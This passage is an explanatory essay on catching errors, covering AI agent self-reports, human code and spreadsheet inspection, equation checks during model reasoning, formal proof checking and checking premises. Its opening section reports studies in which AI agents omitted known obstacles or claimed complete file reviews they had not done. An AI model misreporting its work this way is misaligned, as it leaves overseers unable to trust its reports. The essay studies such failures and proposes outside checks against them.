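This was probably a failure to report as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the overview of OpenAI's safety document, which describes the models as more likely to omit "known obstacles". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception". But the testers may have known about obstacles that the model hadn't noticed. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The instructions may have made the model mention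 what it had already noticed, or made it look back over its work for problems, so this result doesn't show whether the model had failed to notice the obstacles or only failed to report them.

A larger study measured how often such reports mislead. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models sets of files with planted defects to review in five scenarios. The transcripts showed which files each agent had read. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't read all of them. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs (59% to 96%, depending on the model), it either claimed to have finished the review or said nothing about the gap. About 55% of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report.

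Tosato's measure compares what the agents did with what they claimed and excludes intent by design, so it can't distinguish a failure to notice from a failure to report. An agent may have lost track of which files it had read, or it may have known that some were left.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything. The unread files, rather than the false claims, probably caused the extra misses, since an agent is unlikely to find a defect in a file it hasn't read. But the false claims took away the reader's reason to look again. When the main agent was required to delegate parts of the review to other agents, more files were read, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

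A simple outside program would catch many of these reports by comparing the files an agent opened with the files it was asked to review. The program wouldn't need to judge the quality of the work, but it also couldn't show that the work was done well, because an agent can open a file and still miss what is wrong with it.

### Inspection by one person and by groups

Software companies have long had people inspect one another's programs. Panko reports that people who inspect software alone find 40% to 60% of the errors, while groups find 70% to 80%. People working alone find fewer if they rush or go on too long.

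In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), sixty students each inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, then inspected it again in groups of three. Working alone, they caught 63% of the errors and were overconfident about how well they had done. The groups caught 83%, but only by pooling what their members had already found. No group found an error that all its members had missed, and one group lost an error that a member had found alone.

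If the students had missed errors independently, all three would have missed an error 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37), and the groups would have caught 95%. They caught only 83%, probably because most students missed the same difficult errors. For example, with invented individual detection rates of 87% for each of five errors and 23% for each of the other three, students working alone would catch 63% on average and groups of three would catch 83%. Panko found that some types of error were especially hard to detect, and that groups helped most with those.

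Adding reviewers helps less if they all tend to miss the same errors. This is why models gain more from a checker in an unrelated model family than from one in their own.

Panko questions whether the group meeting is necessary, since people could inspect the work separately and combine their lists. A meeting might help discard false alarms, but it could also discard real errors. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko distinguishes "Eureka" errors, which anyone can recognise once someone points them out, from "Cassandra" errors, which are hard to prove even after someone finds them. A reviewer who finds a Cassandra error may not be able to convince the others.

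Inspection also takes a lot of time. Panko estimates that software developers have to spend about a third of their time on testing and inspection to detect a reasonable share of errors. Inspecting only the difficult parts isn't a good way to save time, because the simple parts can contain more errors in total. In spreadsheets, long formulas are more likely to be wrong, but there are usually far more short ones. If a spreadsheet has 20 long formulas with a 10% error rate and 200 short ones with a 2% error rate, we would expect two errors in the long formulas and four in the short ones.

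Inspectors can't tell whether a program does what its users need unless they know what those needs are, so a formal inspection usually begins with a meeting at which the author explains the program's requirements and how it works. But if the author has misunderstood the requirements, the inspectors may come away with the same misunderstanding.

### Checks during reasoning

A program can carry out some checks while a model is still reasoning. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, tested this on symbolic mathematics, where models write many equations that a computer can check. The method has four steps:

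1. As the model writes, a program picks out each equation once it is complete.
2. A computer algebra system compares the two sides. If the equation contains symbols such as x, it substitutes numbers for them first.
3. If the sides disagree, the program stops the model and deletes anything it has written after the faulty step. It then adds a short message saying that the line is wrong, often with the two conflicting values.
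4. The model continues from there. The program can interrupt it up to three times per question.

If a model writes (x + 1)² = x² + 1, for example, the program might try x = 2 and get 9 on one side and 5 on the other. It would report the mismatch, but the model would have to work out the correct expansion.

Elimelech and colleagues gave three open-weight models 2,700 easy to intermediate problems, each five times with the checks and five times without. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracy figures.

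| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Share of answers interrupted | Reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 2% |

The checks added little computation. Each took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, leaving the graphics chips free to run the model. The models wrote 6% to 7% more text, mostly to redo steps after a correction. Because the program caught errors almost at once, it deleted only 1 to 16 tokens per answer on average.

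To find out where the gains came from, the researchers ran the same equation test on the finished answers written without checks, so they could compare answers containing a failed equation in both conditions. Accuracy on these answers was 6 to 10 percentage points higher when the program had interrupted the model. Accuracy on the other answers was nearly the same in both conditions.

The method gives a model a reliable sign of where the error is, which it often lacks when it checks its own work. The correction in the paper's example also begins with "Wait", a word that Tsui found makes models much more likely to correct errors in their own output. The experiment compared only full checking with no checking, so some of the gain could come from the wording. A version that added "Wait" at the same places without giving the conflicting values would help separate the two effects.

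The checks helped most with problems that a model solved only some of the time. About 82% of Qwen3 30B's gain came from problems it had solved in one, two or three of its four other attempts. Its results improved less on problems it had never solved, probably because a message pointing out a faulty line doesn't give the model a new method.

A failed equation doesn't always mean a wrong answer. Without the checks, Qwen3 30B got 37.6% of its answers wrong, but at least 53% contained an equation that failed the test, so at least 15% were right despite containing a failed equation. In some of these, the model may have made an error and recovered, while others may have been false alarms. For example, a model that writes x² = 2x + 3 in order to solve for x has made no mistake, but the two sides differ for most values of x. The program uses simple rules to skip such equations, but the rules miss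 some.

An equation that passes isn't certain to be right either, because the program tries only some values. More importantly, the program checks each equation without reference to the question. It can't catch an error the model has expressed in words, a poor choice of method or a correct calculation from a false premise. In the gift bag problem, GPT-3.5 started from a false premise, but its equations, 12 × 0.75 = 9 and 9 × $2 = $18, are both true, so this method would have missed the error.

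### Formal proof checking

Formal proof checking tests the logic as well as the calculations. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a precise, machine-readable language such as Lean. A program accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules, so it rejects true steps that are not fully justified as well as false ones. This leaves mathematicians much less room to disagree than they had with short written proofs.

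Writing a proof this way used to take so much work that people seldom did it for very long proofs. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Groups are mathematical descriptions of symmetry, and the theorem lists all the finite ones that can't be broken down into smaller groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the formal version in 24 days.

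The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The experts who wrote those arguments had missed these errors when checking their own work, and so had the experts who read them. Errors are likely in work this long. Even if each page had a 99.99% chance of being free of errors, independently of the others, the chance that all 15,000 pages were free of them would be only 22%. But the theorem still held. A proof can contain an error and still reach a true conclusion, and a mathematician can often repair a faulty step without changing the rest of the argument.

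The program's result also doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Even if the agents made mistakes, overlooked them and described their work too favourably, the program would still reject any step that didn't follow. Readers who can run the program and inspect what it checked don't have to trust the agents' account of their work.

People still have to read the definitions and the final statement themselves, because the proof-checking program can't establish that the formal theorem means what they think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove a claim about every whole number greater than 2, but mistypes the condition so that it covers only numbers both greater than 2 and less than 2. No number meets that condition, so any claim about all such numbers is true, and the program will accept a proof of it. The definitions and final statement are usually far shorter than the proof, so reading them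 is much easier than checking every step. People also have to trust that the program works correctly and accept the axioms it starts from.

### Checking the question and the premises

Panko's wall-bid task shows how an error can pass all of these checks. Students who forgot that the crew had two people calculated the pay as 24 hours × $10 = $240. An equation checker would accept this. A formal proof could show that the bid follows from the figures in the spreadsheet, and an inspector who saw only the spreadsheet would have no reason to expect a second worker.

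The surest way to catch this error is to go back to the original instructions. Another person could work out the bid from them without seeing the first spreadsheet, then compare totals. Only 11 of the 72 students made this mistake, so two students picked at random would both have made it only about 2% of the time, and comparing their answers would usually expose it if one of them had made it. The drawback is that this doubles the work.

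Even this wouldn't reveal an error in the instructions. If they listed brick at $2 per cubic foot when it actually cost $3, both people could follow them perfectly and agree on a bid that was too low. Someone would have to check the price with a supplier.
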